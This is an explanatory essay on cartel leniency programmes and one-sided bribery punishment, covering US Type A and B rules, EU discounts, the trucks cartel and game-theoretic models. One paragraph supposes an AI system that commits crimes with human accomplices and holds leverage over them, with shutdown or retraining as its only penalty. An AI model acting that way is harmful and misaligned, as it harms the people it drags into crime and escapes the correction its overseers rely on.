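# Leniency and one-sided punishment as ways to break the silence of accomplices

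## How shared guilt keeps accomplices silent

People who commit a crime together usually hold the best evidence against one another, but they usually keep quiet because exposing the others would mean exposing themselves. Legislators have tried to break that silence in two main ways. The first is leniency programmes in antitrust law, which apply to cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree to fix prices, rig bids or divide markets. Under the published rules of these programmes, a cartel member who confesses and cooperates escapes some or all of the penalty. The second is one-sided punishment, which economists call asymmetric punishment and which bribery law uses in some places. It punishes one party to an illegal deal, such as the official who takes a bribe, and spares the other, such as the citizen who pays it. Both are meant to make it safe for one accomplice to talk, so that the others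 can no longer count on his silence.

Accomplices are people who knowingly took part in a crime, whether as organisers or helpers. They share guilt when each is punishable for the same crime, so that none can expose the others without exposing himself. Suppose an exporter pays a customs clerk to stamp false papers, and nobody else sees the money change hands. Suppose also that the law punishes them alike, as Turkish law did when *Strategic Aspects of Voluntary Disclosure Programs for Corruption Offences* (Nell, 2007) examined it, with four to twelve years in prison for the official and the same for the payer. The exporter could send the clerk to prison by reporting the bribe, but he would also be reporting his own offence. The clerk is in the same position, so each is safe only while the other stays quiet.

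Suppose each man faces a penalty of 100, and the police have a one in ten chance of finding out unaided. Each man's penalty is then 10 on average if both stay silent, and 100 if either confesses. Doubling the penalty raises these figures to 20 and 200, which makes the bribe less attractive beforehand but confession even less attractive afterwards. Nell makes the same point about real bribery statutes, that high penalties deter people from starting but also trap those who already have. The exporter can come back next year with another set of false papers, and the clerk will find it hard to refuse him.

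### Evidence in place of a contract

Accomplices have to trust each other to carry out the deal as well as to stay silent. If the exporter pays first, he has to trust the clerk to stamp the papers, and if the clerk stamps first, he has to trust the exporter to pay. Honest traders can rely on a contract that a court will enforce, but criminals mostly cannot. Counsel's *The illegality principle* traces the English rule back to *Everet v Williams*, the "Highwayman's Case" of 1725, in which the court refused to settle accounts between partners in crime. The rule is now less strict in one respect. According to Irish Legal News' *UKSC*, the UK Supreme Court rejected the argument of a man who wanted to keep £620,000 that another had given him to bet on inside information, even though he never placed the bets. But refunding money for a deal that fell through is different from ordering someone to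 carry the deal out, and a briber who sued for his stamp would have to reveal the bribe to a judge.

The economist Thomas Schelling regarded the right to be sued as one of the most valuable rights in business, since a person whom others can sue can make promises that they will believe (Washington Monthly, *How Violence Is a Source of Trust*, 2013). He also described a possible substitute for that right, in an example that *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy* (Gambetta and Przepiorka, 2019) takes as its starting point. A kidnapper would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but the kidnapper has no reason to believe him. Schelling's solution was for the prisoner to confess a crime of his own to the kidnapper or, if he had none to confess, to commit one in front of him. The kidnapper could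 then expose that crime if the prisoner informed on him.

The sociologists Gambetta and Przepiorka generalise the trick to include secrets about crimes other than the planned one. Shared guilt is the narrower case in which the joint crime itself supplies the evidence. Only one side may hold such a secret, as when a gang makes a novice commit an offence before admitting him and tells him nothing in return. The trick works only if the authorities are likely to punish the offence once somebody informs them, but unlikely to discover it by themselves, because a threat to reveal a secret is empty if the secret is about to come out anyway. The authorities then unknowingly enforce the accomplices' agreement at the state's expense.

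Some criminals appear to understand this. Washington Monthly quotes an account of a boss in the Camorra, the Neapolitan mafia, who had all his men fire at least once when they carried out a murder together, so that each was a hostage to the rest.

Gambetta and Przepiorka ran an experiment with 186 students in Bologna to see whether ordinary people would find the same solution. Two players decided separately whether to enter a joint venture. If either stayed out, both kept €4.50. If both went in, a coin toss put one of them in charge of the proceeds, and he could share them (€6.50 each) or run off (€8.50 for him, a loss of €1 for his partner). A selfish player who expects his partner to be just as selfish should stay out, since an even chance of €8.50 or minus €1 is worth only €3.75. After eight rounds, the experimenters labelled 94 students "hawks" because they had chosen to run off at least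 three times. In some of the later rounds, a player who knew his partner was a hawk could pay 50 cents to fine him €4. If both were known hawks, each could also choose to fine the other only if the other fined him.

Hawks who knew each other's labels cooperated more when fines were possible. Those who had chosen to reveal their label cooperated about as much as the well-behaved students. But only a small minority saw the advantage of revealing it. Hawks revealed their label less often when it exposed them to a fine than when it didn't, as one would expect of people who have something to hide and haven't thought of it as an asset.

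Imposing the fine in Bologna also cost little, unless the partner had chosen to retaliate. Under a law without leniency, an accomplice who goes to the police is convicted too. Buccirossi and Spagnolo (2005) model this problem in *Leniency Policies and Illegal Transactions*. If an official takes a bribe and does nothing in return, a briber who reports him must pay the full fine on top of the money he has already lost, so a calculating briber stays silent. The official knows this and would cheat, so the briber, who foresees it, never pays the bribe. In the model, a one-off bribe therefore cannot happen when the law punishes both sides in full.

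Real accomplices are less cool-headed. Nell describes a network inside the French oil company Elf Aquitaine, allegedly set up to fund political corruption, that ended when the others threw out one member and he reported them in revenge. A cheated partner may inform out of anger, and the fear that he might gives a threat to inform some force. Still, shared guilt is probably better at keeping accomplices quiet than at making them keep their word, because silence is in each accomplice's interest, while carrying out a threat to inform would hurt the informer too.

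### What else holds accomplices together

Shared guilt keeps accomplices silent through the threat of a legal penalty. The law created this bond, so it is the one the law can most easily loosen. Paolo Campana, a sociologist who writes on organised crime, argues in *A matter of mistrust*, an article for Canada's federal police (RCMP), that the state makes information compromising by attaching a penalty to the act, and can lower the information's value by offering a bargain to those who talk. But accomplices may have other reasons to stay together.

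Continuing profit is one reason accomplices stay silent. A clerk who expects a bribe every month would lose that income by reporting, even if he went unpunished, and the exporter who bribes him can keep him quiet by threatening to take the business elsewhere. Buccirossi and Spagnolo point out that repeated dealing can sustain a corrupt relationship without the partners exchanging any evidence. Immunity weakens this bond only by making each partner worry that the other will use it. To give the clerk a direct reason to report, the state has to offer him more than he expects to earn by staying silent.

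Accomplices also stay silent because they fear revenge. Campana recounts that Tommaso Buscetta, a Sicilian mafioso who became a state witness, lost eight relatives in the mafia war of 1982–84, and that the killers murdered more after he changed sides. A state can hide a witness and his family under new names, but it can do much less for someone who reports his accomplices and wants to keep living in the same town and working in the same trade.

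Of the reasons accomplices stay silent, loyalty and shame are the hardest to address by law. The clerk may like the exporter or be his cousin. He may also dread telling his wife and colleagues what he did, which he might still have to do even if he were exempt from prison. Buccirossi and Spagnolo note that "snitches" have a bad name in most modern cultures, even where their informing does a great deal of good.

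There is a little evidence on how much two of these bonds matter. Campana and Varese (2013), in *Cooperation in criminal organizations*, used Italian police wiretaps on a Camorra clan near Naples and a Russian mafia group in Rome. They coded some 1,400 contacts among 51 members of the clan and 295 among 22 members of the Russian group to see which pairs dealt with each other most. Kinship predicted contact, but having shared information about violent acts predicted it more strongly, even for tasks such as money laundering that need no violence. If that result holds generally, it is encouraging for reformers, because the law can loosen the stronger bond, shared guilt, but not the family tie. It comes from only two groups, though, and the causation could run the other way, since men who already work closely together have more occasion to talk about killings. Part of what looks like family loyalty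 may also be fear, since, as Campana observes, a relative is easy to find and therefore easy to punish.

### Four levers

A state that wants an accomplice to talk has four levers, and many countries use several of them together.

Leniency can spare whoever reports first. Its strongest form is first-in immunity, which fully exempts the first cartel member to report, and no other, from the penalty. Because only one member can get immunity, it can start a race in which each reports because he expects another to report first if he waits.

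The law can spare one side from punishment. Under one-sided punishment, the exporter in the example would face no penalty whether or not he reported, so he and the clerk would never share guilt. Conditional immunity would exempt him only if he reported.

The state can pay an informant a whistleblower reward, usually a share of the fine it collects from the others involved. The reward can persuade people to report even when silence is both safe and profitable.

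Protection is meant to reduce any retaliation a reporter suffers from the people he exposed or their allies. It ranges from a new identity for a mafia witness to rules that shield an employee from dismissal.

Whether any of these measures works depends on its details. Prosecutors have long traded lighter sentences for testimony, but they do so case by case and after an arrest, so an accomplice cannot count on one in advance. Nell gives the example of the German football referee Robert Hoyzer, who testified against members of a match-fixing ring and then received a longer sentence than the prosecution had asked for. Rules fixed and published in advance are therefore preferable. The rules also have to cover everything the reporter has done. A firm that rigged a tender and bribed the official responsible gains little from immunity for the first offence if confessing it reveals the second, which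 is why Spagnolo (2016) proposed a single office where firms and individuals could report several crimes at once and receive leniency for all of them. One-sided punishment deters only if the spared party can report. Basu, Basu and Cordella, in *Asymmetric Punishment as an Instrument of Corruption Control*, find that where whistleblowing is not feasible, how the law divides the penalty between the two sides affects the size of bribes but not whether the law deters them.

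### What people disagree about

Such laws might break up existing groups or stop new ones from forming, and the two effects are easy to confuse. A confession shows that one cartel has ended but is little evidence of how many others are starting, and a law that deterred every cartel would produce no confessions at all. Advocates often care more about prevention. For example, the economist Kaushik Basu, quoted in niepelt.ch's *Certain Bribe Giving Should Be Treated As Legal*, argues for legalising the payment of some bribes because an official who expects the payer to inform on him will not take the money.

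The third dispute is about whether these laws can help wrongdoers. Buccirossi and Spagnolo argue that they can, and the earlier example shows how. Suppose that the false stamp is worth 200 to the exporter, that he pays the clerk first, and that anyone who reports goes free but forfeits his gains from the crime. If the clerk pockets the bribe and does nothing, silence costs the exporter 10 on average and reporting costs him nothing, so he reports. If the clerk delivers, silence is worth 170 to the exporter (nine chances in ten of keeping the 200, less the 10), so he stays quiet. The clerk can foresee this, so he delivers. Leniency makes the exporter's threat to report believable, which it was not when the law punished both men in full, and a bribe that mistrust would have prevented now goes through.

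Nell found this flaw in the Turkish code, which exempted a briber who reported at any time before an investigation began. He would exempt the briber only if he reports after the official has done the favour, so that he cannot use the threat of reporting to extract it. Schikora reports that the chance to blow the whistle can stabilise corrupt deals, and that this effect disappears when only the official receives leniency and may keep most of the bribe. That arrangement is nearly the reverse of Basu's proposal. Buccirossi and Spagnolo would rather pay reporters more than the crime could earn them. None of them concludes that leniency is a mistake in itself, but they disagree about whom to spare, when and how generously.

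The last part of the text asks the same three questions about an AI system that has a hold over human accomplices, people who have helped it commit crimes and cannot expose it without exposing themselves. Hardly anyone has studied that case. It differs from the case of the clerk and the exporter because only the people could go to prison. Gambetta and Przepiorka argue that compromising information is useless among parties who are immune to enforcement. The accomplices would then have little hold over the AI system, just as a novice has little hold over a gang, unless the prospect of shutdown or retraining affected the system as a penalty affects a person.

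## The case for immunity for the first cartel member to confess

Supporters of immunity for the first member to confess expect it to break up existing cartels, because some member will take the offer, and to discourage new ones, because firms know a partner might take it. The United States was the first to try the idea and needed two attempts to make it work.

### The American rules

The Antitrust Division, which prosecutes cartels for the US Department of Justice, started its first leniency programme in 1978. O'Brien (2017), writing as a Division official in *Leniency Program FAQ Updates*, reports that the programme drew about one application a year and exposed no international or large domestic cartels, which she blames on weak incentives.

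In August 1993 the Division changed the programme in three ways. Immunity became automatic for a qualifying company that reported a cartel before the Division had heard of it from anyone else. A company that came forward later could still get immunity, but it wasn't guaranteed. The Division also agreed not to prosecute directors and employees who came forward with their company, cooperated and met certain conditions.

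Automatic immunity matters because a company would otherwise have to decide whether to confess without knowing how prosecutors will treat it. The US Department of Justice's *Corporate Leniency Policy* of 1993 promised that leniency "will be granted" to a company that reported before an investigation and met six conditions. A company could go through those conditions with its lawyer before admitting anything. The referee Robert Hoyzer had no such promise when he testified.

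By 2003 the Division was receiving about one application a month, and by 2010 it reported a rate nearly twenty times the original. Between 1996 and 2010 companies incurred more than $5 billion in US antitrust fines, over 90 per cent of it in investigations that leniency applicants had assisted. These figures come from the Division and cover confessions and fines, not cartels that never formed. O'Brien also says a leniency programme needs severe penalties and a real fear of detection, so better rules alone would probably not have been enough.

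*7-3.000*, the chapter on criminal antitrust cases in the US Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, sets out the current rules. To qualify for Type A leniency, a company must report before the Antitrust Division has begun an investigation or heard of the cartel from any other source. It must report promptly once it discovers the offence, confess fully in its own name, and cooperate throughout the investigation. It must also do its best to compensate the victims, repair the harm and improve its compliance programme. A company does not qualify if it coerced anyone into the cartel or was clearly the cartel's leader or originator. If a company meets these conditions, the Division charges neither the company nor any current director, officer or employee who cooperates fully.

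A company that doesn't qualify for Type A, typically because the Division already knows something, can apply for Type B. Its duties are much the same, but it must be the first to qualify, and the Division must not yet have evidence likely to convict it. The Division must also decide that immunity would not be unfair to the other members, considering the applicant's role, its criminal history and how late it came forward. Under Type B, members can still race to report after they learn of an investigation. The news may even start the race, since every member then knows that the authorities are looking and that one of them may still get immunity.

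The duties to report promptly and to repair the harm date from April 2022, when the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy and Issues Revised Plain Language Answers* announced them. Without the duty to report promptly, a company could discover its part in a cartel, keep profiting from it and wait to confess until investigators came near. The Division may still find it hard to prove when a company's managers first knew of the cartel.

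Protection for employees matters because the people who decide whether a company confesses may be the people who fixed the prices. An individual faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of $1 million, according to *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Morrison Foerster. A sales director who expected his company's confession to send him to prison would have good reason to prevent it. He is protected under Type A if he cooperates, but under Type B his protection is at the Division's discretion. Former employees have no presumption of protection under either type.

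Some defence lawyers objected when the Division spelled this out in 2017, warning that companies would be slower to apply. O'Brien replied that the Division protected the vast majority of current staff in Type B cases and would continue to, though it could leave out the "highly culpable". She also argued that a company that stays silent to shield one executive exposes all its other guilty employees, any of whom might report first. An individual can get leniency under a separate policy if he reports before anyone else and before an investigation begins, cooperates fully, and neither coerced others nor clearly led the cartel. A company can therefore lose the race to one of its own managers. In a March 2026 speech, *Acting Deputy Assistant Attorney General Daniel Glad Delivers Keynote*, Glad said the race had become faster still now that the Division also pays rewards to informants.

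A company racing to confess first needs time to find out what its staff have done, but it may lose its place while it investigates. The Division deals with this by issuing a "marker", which holds the first applicant's place. To get one, the applicant must report some sign of a criminal antitrust offence, give its name, and describe the industry precisely enough for the Division to check that the place is free. While one company holds the marker, no other can get one for the same cartel. Morrison Foerster report that in September 2026 Glad urged companies to ask for a marker at the first sign of wrongdoing, before they had finished investigating.

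Once the applicant has supplied enough information, the Division sends a conditional letter, which grants immunity as long as the applicant meets its obligations. The Division normally sends the final letter only after the investigation and any prosecutions have ended. Meanwhile, it can withdraw an employee's protection if, for example, he obstructs the investigation or keeps taking part in the cartel after his company has told him to stop.

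Leniency also doesn't cover everything a company might have to confess. O'Brien explains that it extends to crimes committed to further the cartel, but not to conduct that is mainly another kind of fraud or corruption, and that it doesn't bind other parts of the Department. Spagnolo proposes a single reporting office to close this gap.

The Division encourages companies to confess to more than one cartel. A company that is too late for immunity in one case can earn credit in that case by reporting a second cartel, an arrangement called Leniency Plus. If it pleads guilty without mentioning the second cartel and the Division later discovers it, prosecutors ask for a heavier sentence, which the Division calls Penalty Plus. One confession can therefore lead to others in neighbouring markets.

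The antitrust rules are unusual in giving so much weight to who comes first. Mondaq's *U.S. DOJ Releases New Uniform Corporate Enforcement Policy* describes the Department's March 2026 policy on corporate crimes other than antitrust offences. Under it, a company can still avoid prosecution after a whistleblower has gone to the authorities, if it reports promptly and within 120 days of receiving the whistleblower's internal complaint. The difference makes sense because a cartel member always has an accomplice who could confess first, which a company that committed fraud by itself does not.

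### The European rules and the trucks cartel

The EU has had a leniency programme since 1996, and a 2006 notice still governs it, according to *Leniency*, a page by the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law. Under the terms set out in a guide on Mondaq, the first company to report pays no fine if its evidence enables the Commission to carry out a targeted inspection or establish the infringement. It can secure its place with a marker, which the Commission introduced with the 2006 notice (European Commission, *Competition*, 2006).

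The Commission can fine companies but cannot imprison anyone. It also reduces the fines of companies that come forward later, if their evidence adds significant value to its file. The first of these companies gets 30 to 50 per cent off, the next 20 to 30 per cent, and any others up to 20 per cent.

The trucks cartel shows how much money can depend on the order in which companies confess. Its members included MAN, Volvo/Renault, Daimler, Iveco and DAF, which together made about nine out of ten medium and heavy trucks sold in Europe, according to Vestager (2016), in *Statement by Commissioner Vestager on decision to fine truck producers €2.93 billion*. From 1997 to 2011 they coordinated their factory list prices and how they passed the cost of stricter emission rules on to customers. They first exchanged information by phone and at events such as trade fairs, then electronically through their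 German subsidiaries from 2004, according to CMS's *European Commission imposes record fines on truck producers after cartel settlement*.

MAN revealed the truck makers' cartel to the European Commission and paid no fine. Inspectors raided the companies in January 2011, according to King & Wood Mallesons' *Truck manufacturers are reeling after EC’s hit-and-run with record cartel fines* (2016), and the Commission announced its decision in July 2016. The Commission's *Antitrust* (2016) gives the total fines as €2,926,499,000, a record at the time.

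The European Commission said in 2017 that Volvo/Renault, Daimler and Iveco also supplied evidence. A&L Goodbody's *European Commission Imposes Juggernaut Fines of Almost €3 Billion on Truck Companies* lists the discounts they received. A sixth member, Scania, did not cooperate, and the Commission fined it separately in 2017, as Pinsent Masons' *Commission fines Scania €881 million for participation in cartel* reports.

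| Truck maker | Discount for evidence | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| MAN | 100%, as the first to report | None (about €1.2 billion avoided) |
| Volvo/Renault | 40% | €670 million |
| Daimler | 30% | €1,009 million |
| Iveco | 10% | €495 million |
| DAF | None | €753 million |
| Scania | None | €881 million |

The fines also depend on how much each company sold, and the five that settled in 2016 received a further 10 per cent off, which made no difference to MAN because it paid no fine. Still, the fine MAN avoided was larger than any the others paid.

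The timing reflects less well on the programme. The cartel began a year after the Commission first offered leniency and lasted fourteen years, so its members could have confessed at almost any point. The fines explain why a member would want to confess first, but not why nobody confessed sooner.

### Why silence becomes dangerous

Economists began to model leniency formally in the early 2000s. *Endogenous Antitrust Enforcement in the Presence of a Corporate Leniency Program* (Harrington and Chang, 2012) traces the work to a 2003 paper by Massimo Motta and Michele Polo, followed by others, including Spagnolo (2003) and Harrington (2008). The models vary, and some effects of leniency help cartels, but Harrington and Chang report an overall conclusion that leniency makes collusion more difficult.

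Supporters argue that immunity gives cartel members more reason to confess. The first member to confess avoids the fine, though he still gives up some profit and faces whatever his former partners do to him. If he believes the cartel is safe, those losses may be enough to keep him silent. But his partners have the same offer, and if one of them confesses first, he can no longer get immunity and must pay the full fine. He may therefore confess even though he would have preferred everyone to stay silent.

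Harrington and Chang's model shows how leniency can weaken a cartel from within. In each period, every member sees how profitable the market is, then decides simultaneously whether to keep its price high or undercut the others and whether to apply for leniency. If nobody applies, the authorities may still catch the cartel. If one member applies, the authorities convict every member, but the applicant pays a reduced fine or nothing. The cartel survives only if every member does best by keeping its price high and not applying for leniency.

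A member that plans to undercut its partners can apply for leniency on the same day. It takes the extra sales and no longer has to worry that the authorities will discover the cartel or that a cheated partner will report it first. Leniency makes both confessing and cheating safer, so firms that can see this have less reason to trust each other enough to form a cartel. Harrington and Chang show that a leniency programme can reduce the number of cartels even if no firm applies.

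All this depends on the authorities being able to catch some cartels unaided. Harrington and Chang point out that a member will apply for leniency only if that seems better than risking being caught, so few will apply if the risk is very low. In their model, a programme can increase the number of cartels if leniency cases take up too much of the authority's time and penalties are low.

### A worked example

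Suppose two builders have secretly agreed to take turns winning council contracts. Each has gained 20 from the agreement and faces a fine of 100. If neither reports, the authorities have a one in ten chance of discovering the agreement. A builder who reports gives up his gain and loses another 5, which represents all the retaliation he suffers from his former partner and the partner's friends. Let q be a builder's estimate of the chance that his partner will report.

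If both stay silent, he keeps his 20 and faces an average fine of 10, for a net gain of 10. If he stays silent and his partner reports, he keeps the 20 but pays the full fine of 100, for a net loss of 80. His expected payoff from silence is therefore 10(1 − q) − 80q, or 10 − 90q.

Without leniency, a builder who reports loses 105, which is the fine of 100 plus the retaliation cost of 5. Even if he were certain that his partner was about to report, he would lose only 80 by staying silent, so neither builder reports.

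Suppose the law gives immunity to the first to report, and a coin toss decides who was first if both do. A builder who reports alone loses only the 5. If his partner also reports, which has probability q, he has an even chance of paying 100, which costs him another 50 on average. Reporting pays −5 − 50q and silence pays 10 − 90q, so reporting is better when q is above 0.375.

The table gives the payoffs for several values of q. Its last column adds a reward of 20 for the first to report.

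| Chance that the partner reports (q) | Silence | Reporting without leniency | Reporting with immunity | Reporting with immunity and a reward of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −105 | −5 | 15 |
| 0.25 | −12.5 | −105 | −17.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −35 | −105 | −30 | −15 |
| 1 | −80 | −105 | −55 | −45 |

With immunity alone, the builders can end up in either of two stable situations. If each is sure that the other will stay silent, silence yields 10 and reporting yields −5, so both stay silent. If each is sure that the other will report, reporting yields −55 and silence yields −80, so both rush to report. The law and the fines allow either outcome, so which one occurs depends on what each builder expects the other to do.

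O'Brien calls leniency a "winner-take-all prisoner's dilemma", which is a little too strong for this case, because confessing is better only for a builder who thinks his partner is fairly likely to confess. In a true prisoner's dilemma, confessing is better whatever the other prisoner does.

The authorities can make the race more likely by raising the fine or the chance of detection. Doubling the fine to 200 lowers the threshold from 0.375 to about 0.06, so a slight suspicion would be enough to make a builder report. Without leniency, higher penalties make reporting less likely. With leniency and the original fine, doubling the chance of detection to one in five lowers the threshold to about 0.17. If that chance rose above one in four, a builder would report even if he trusted his partner completely.

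Increasing the retaliation cost from 5 to 15, by contrast, raises the threshold to 0.625. At 30 or more, the builder never gains by reporting, however suspicious he is.

The example also shows a drawback of the European discounts. Suppose a builder who has stayed silent can still cooperate after his partner reports, at no further cost, and get the 40 per cent discount that Volvo/Renault received. His fine is then 60 instead of 100, so waiting is less dangerous, and the threshold rises to 0.75. The discount therefore weakens the race to report, but it also gives the authorities evidence from more than one member, which may help them convict the rest.

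In a group of two, the American rule against immunity for ringleaders can also weaken the race to report. If one builder clearly set up the scheme and therefore cannot get immunity, he will never report. His partner knows this, so he has no reason to hurry. He gets 10 for silence and −5 for reporting, so he stays silent too. Allowing the organiser immunity, however, seems unjust, because he would go free by naming his helper.

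Larger cartels are harder to assess because extra members make a confession more likely but joining a crowded race to confess less worthwhile. If each partner has a one in ten chance of reporting, independently of the others, a builder with one partner faces a 10 per cent risk of being reported. With four partners, the risk is about 34 per cent. But if all five members race, each has only a one in five chance of immunity, and the average fine is 80, compared with 50 when two race.

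A reward of 20 for the first to report turns the problem into a true prisoner's dilemma, in which each builder does best to report even if he trusts the other. A builder who reports alone ends up with 15 instead of −5. If both report, each has an even chance of the reward, so reporting pays 15 − 60q, which is more than the 10 − 90q from silence at every value of q. Any reward above 15 would be enough, because a builder who is certain of his partner's silence gives up 10 by reporting and bears a cost of 5.

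Immunity without a reward works only if the accomplices distrust each other. Both builders are far better off if neither talks, so they have good reason to reassure each other that they will stay silent, and the offer of immunity doesn't prevent this. The offer works best on partners who have quarrelled or hardly know each other. A change of ownership might also help, because a new owner has no old friendships to protect. Under US rules, a company that discovers a cartel in a business it is buying can usually avoid prosecution if it meets the leniency conditions, reports before the deal closes and agrees to delay the closing.

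Harrington and Chang find a similar pattern across industries. Members of relatively unstable cartels, who have more to gain by undercutting each other, worry about the race for leniency, while members of more stable ones worry mainly about ordinary detection. The truck makers' cartel lasted fourteen years, which fits that pattern, although a low risk of discovery could also explain it. Two builders who have known each other since school can know about the leniency policy and still go on sharing out contracts if each is sure that the other would never talk.

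## The case that leniency can protect cartels

If the two builders ignore the offer of immunity, the leniency programme fails to break up their cartel but does no harm. Some economists argue that a programme can also do harm, by lowering the fine that cartel members expect to pay, discouraging members from cheating their partners, or keeping officials too busy to look for cartels that nobody has reported. It may even help accomplices hold each other to an illegal bargain. Most of these economists still favour leniency in some form and object mainly to particular rules.

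### A discount for everyone

Firms deciding whether to form a cartel consider the fine they would pay if caught, so a reduced fine for confessing may make joining look cheaper. *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution* (Motta and Polo, 2003) models an authority that divides a fixed budget between reviewing industries and prosecuting the cartels it suspects. In the model, any firm that cooperates pays a reduced fine, even if a review has already begun.

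When a review opens, firms in the model can say nothing, which forces the authority to spend another period trying to prove its case. Or they can all confess together, pay the reduced fine, compete for one period and then go back to fixing prices. Motta and Polo call this second plan "Collude and Reveal". The members agree in advance to confess, so nobody betrays the others by doing so.

Suppose the authority has a one in five chance of reviewing the builders' market in any year and, if both stay silent, a two in five chance of then convicting them. With a fine of 100, builders who stay silent each pay an average of 8 a year (0.2 × 0.4 × 100). If everyone who confesses pays only 30, builders who confess whenever they are reviewed each pay an average of 6 (0.2 × 30). They would lose their extra profits more often by confessing, since the authority makes them compete after each confession,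 but a large enough discount would still make the cartel cheaper to run than it was without leniency.

Motta and Polo nevertheless recommend leniency for an authority that is too poor to prevent collusion. Confessions let it interrupt cartels more often and save the cost of prosecution, which leaves money for reviewing other industries. But if the authority is so poor that it can hardly ever convict a silent cartel, the programme achieves nothing because nobody confesses.

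The usual answer to the objection is to give immunity only to the first firm to report and to fine the others in full. If both builders then rush to confess, one pays nothing and the other pays 100, so the plan to confess costs each an average of 10 a year, more than silence costs. Chang and Harrington (2009), in *The Impact of a Corporate Leniency Program on Antitrust Enforcement and Cartelization*, call the saving on fines the "Cartel Amnesty" effect. They weigh it against two effects that hurt cartels. A member who cheats can escape the fine, and a collapsing cartel is certain to be punished because its members race to report.

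*When Can We Expect a Corporate Leniency Program to Result in Fewer Cartels?* (2015), a later paper by Harrington and Chang, gives a simple test of whether the race costs cartel members more than it saves them. It does if the average fine in a race, as a share of the full fine, is higher than the chance of conviction when nobody reports. With two firms and immunity for the first to report, the average is half. Few authorities can convict half of all silent cartels in any one period, so the case that the race costs members more is fairly convincing. Discounts for latecomers weaken that case. If the second builder gets the 40 per cent discount that Volvo/Renault received, he pays 60 per cent of the full fine, and the average falls to 30 per cent.

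Motta and Polo would restrict leniency less. In an earlier version of their model, they found that limiting it to the first firm was worse than offering it to every firm that cooperates. They also find that no firm would confess if the offer closed as soon as an investigation opened. Both results come from a model in which leniency helps mainly by ending investigations quickly, and the race to report, which depends on each firm's fear that a partner will report first, matters less.

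### Immunity that is only partial

A discount can also help a cartel by making cheating more expensive. Chen and Harrington (2005), in *The Impact of the Corporate Leniency Program on Cartel Formation and the Cartel Price Path*, found this effect in a model where the cartel chooses its own prices. In their main example, three firms can charge anything from 0, the competitive price, to 50, the monopoly price. Large price changes make customers suspicious, so the cartel raises its price gradually. A member that cheats can win the whole market by charging slightly less than its partners, but the price war that follows may expose the cartel.

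Chen and Harrington varied the share of the penalty that the first firm to report still has to pay. In their main example, no cartel could form when that share was below 18 per cent. Between 18 and 24 per cent, a cartel could form but had to raise its price more slowly, because a high price would have tempted a member to cheat and report. At about 26 per cent and above, the leniency programme made little or no difference.

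The results changed when detection was one-tenth as sensitive to price changes. Without a leniency programme, the cartel was then worth a little over 1,300 to each member, in the model's units of profit. With a programme that still made the first member to report pay 22 or 24 per cent of the penalty, the cartel was worth more and charged higher prices.

The programme makes cheating on the cartel less profitable, so the cartel can charge more without collapsing. When detection is unlikely, a firm would like to undercut its partners and then keep quiet. But under the programme, its former partners may all rush to report in the next period, so the cheat reports immediately, before they can, and pays 22 per cent of the penalty. That is more than it would have expected to pay if no programme existed.

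Full immunity removes the problem, because a cheat who reports pays nothing. Chen and Harrington find that it always makes collusion harder. In their main example, a cartel can survive without leniency if its members value next period's profit at 66 per cent or more of this period's. With full immunity, they must value it at 86 per cent or more, so only more patient firms can collude.

A firm that reports its cartel may still face follow-on damages, the compensation that victims claim in court, even if it receives full immunity from fines. Chen and Harrington classify the American programme as partial for this reason. But the harmful effect appeared only within a narrow range of discounts and only when detection was weak. The result therefore suggests that a partial programme could backfire, but it is weaker evidence that any existing programme does.

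### Confessions that fill the authority's time

Most early models assumed that a leniency programme would not change the authority's chance of catching a cartel that nobody reports. This is doubtful because self-reporting has replaced customers' complaints, audits and dawn raids as the normal way to detect cartels, as Spagnolo describes in *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*.

Chang and Harrington's model lets that chance change. It contains many industries, and in each period an industry without a cartel may get an opportunity to form one. A cartel can collapse because the authority convicts it, or because a boom makes undercutting so profitable that the members can no longer trust each other. It may form again later. Eventually, new cartels form as often as existing ones collapse, so the share of industries with a cartel, which they call the cartel rate, stays constant.

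To convict a cartel that nobody reports, the authority has to hear of it, take the case and win. If it hears of one cartel in five, takes half of those cases and wins 60 per cent of them, it convicts 6 per cent of cartels in each period. But officials with more cases have less time for each, so they win a smaller share. The conviction rate in turn affects how many cartels form and survive, and therefore the caseload. Chang and Harrington solve for the point at which the number of cartels, the caseload and the conviction rate are consistent with one another.

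In the model, only collapsing cartels produce leniency applications, because members of a healthy cartel prefer to keep their profits. This seems realistic, since Harrington and Chang report a researcher's finding that a firm applied before the cartel had ended in only 13 of the 110 European cases from 1996 to 2012 that had a successful leniency applicant. Convicting a cartel that has already ended punishes its members but doesn't stop any ongoing price-fixing. If the same officials would otherwise have convicted an active cartel, that cartel continues to fix prices.

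Suppose 100 cartels collapse. Using the figures above, the authority would hear of 20 and pursue 10 without leniency. With leniency, members of all 100 confess. If each confession takes half as much work as an ordinary case, the authority's workload from these cartels rises from 10 ordinary cases to the equivalent of 50. Leniency increases this workload whenever a leniency case takes more than a tenth of the work of an ordinary one, because the authority would otherwise have pursued only a tenth of the collapsed cartels.

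Harrington and Chang prove that a leniency programme increases the cartel rate when leniency cases exceed this threshold and penalties are low enough. Penalties matter because leniency makes punishment certain once a cartel collapses, but this deters firms from starting one only if the punishment is severe enough. The result holds even if officials choose their ordinary cases to minimise the number of cartels. Officials could avoid the problem by turning leniency applicants away, but in practice they accept nearly every case they think they can win. If they refused many applicants, members of working cartels might apply hoping to be refused, since the authority could not then prosecute them.

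The 2009 version of the model assumes that officials try to win as many cases as they can, because their superiors can count convictions but not undiscovered cartels. With no enforcement, almost 33 per cent of industries have a cartel. The table shows what happens in three examples when an authority that already prosecutes cartels introduces full immunity. The examples differ only in how the chance of winning a case changes with the caseload.

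| | Unreported cartels pursued, of those the authority hears about | Chance per period that a cartel pays a penalty | Average life of a cartel, in periods | Industries with a cartel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 60% → 40% | 1.9% → 4.5% | 33 → 24 | 20.3% → 10.1% |
| Example B | 60% → 30% | 6.1% → 5.6% | 12 → 19 | 9.1% → 8.1% |
| Example C | 40% → 20% | 5.7% → 4.4% | 13 → 24 | 9.9% → 10.5% |

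In all three examples the authority pursues fewer of the cartels that nobody reports. In Example C this outweighs the benefits of leniency. Fewer kinds of industry can support a cartel, but the cartels that form last almost twice as long. The most stable cartels, whose main risk is ordinary detection, gain most.

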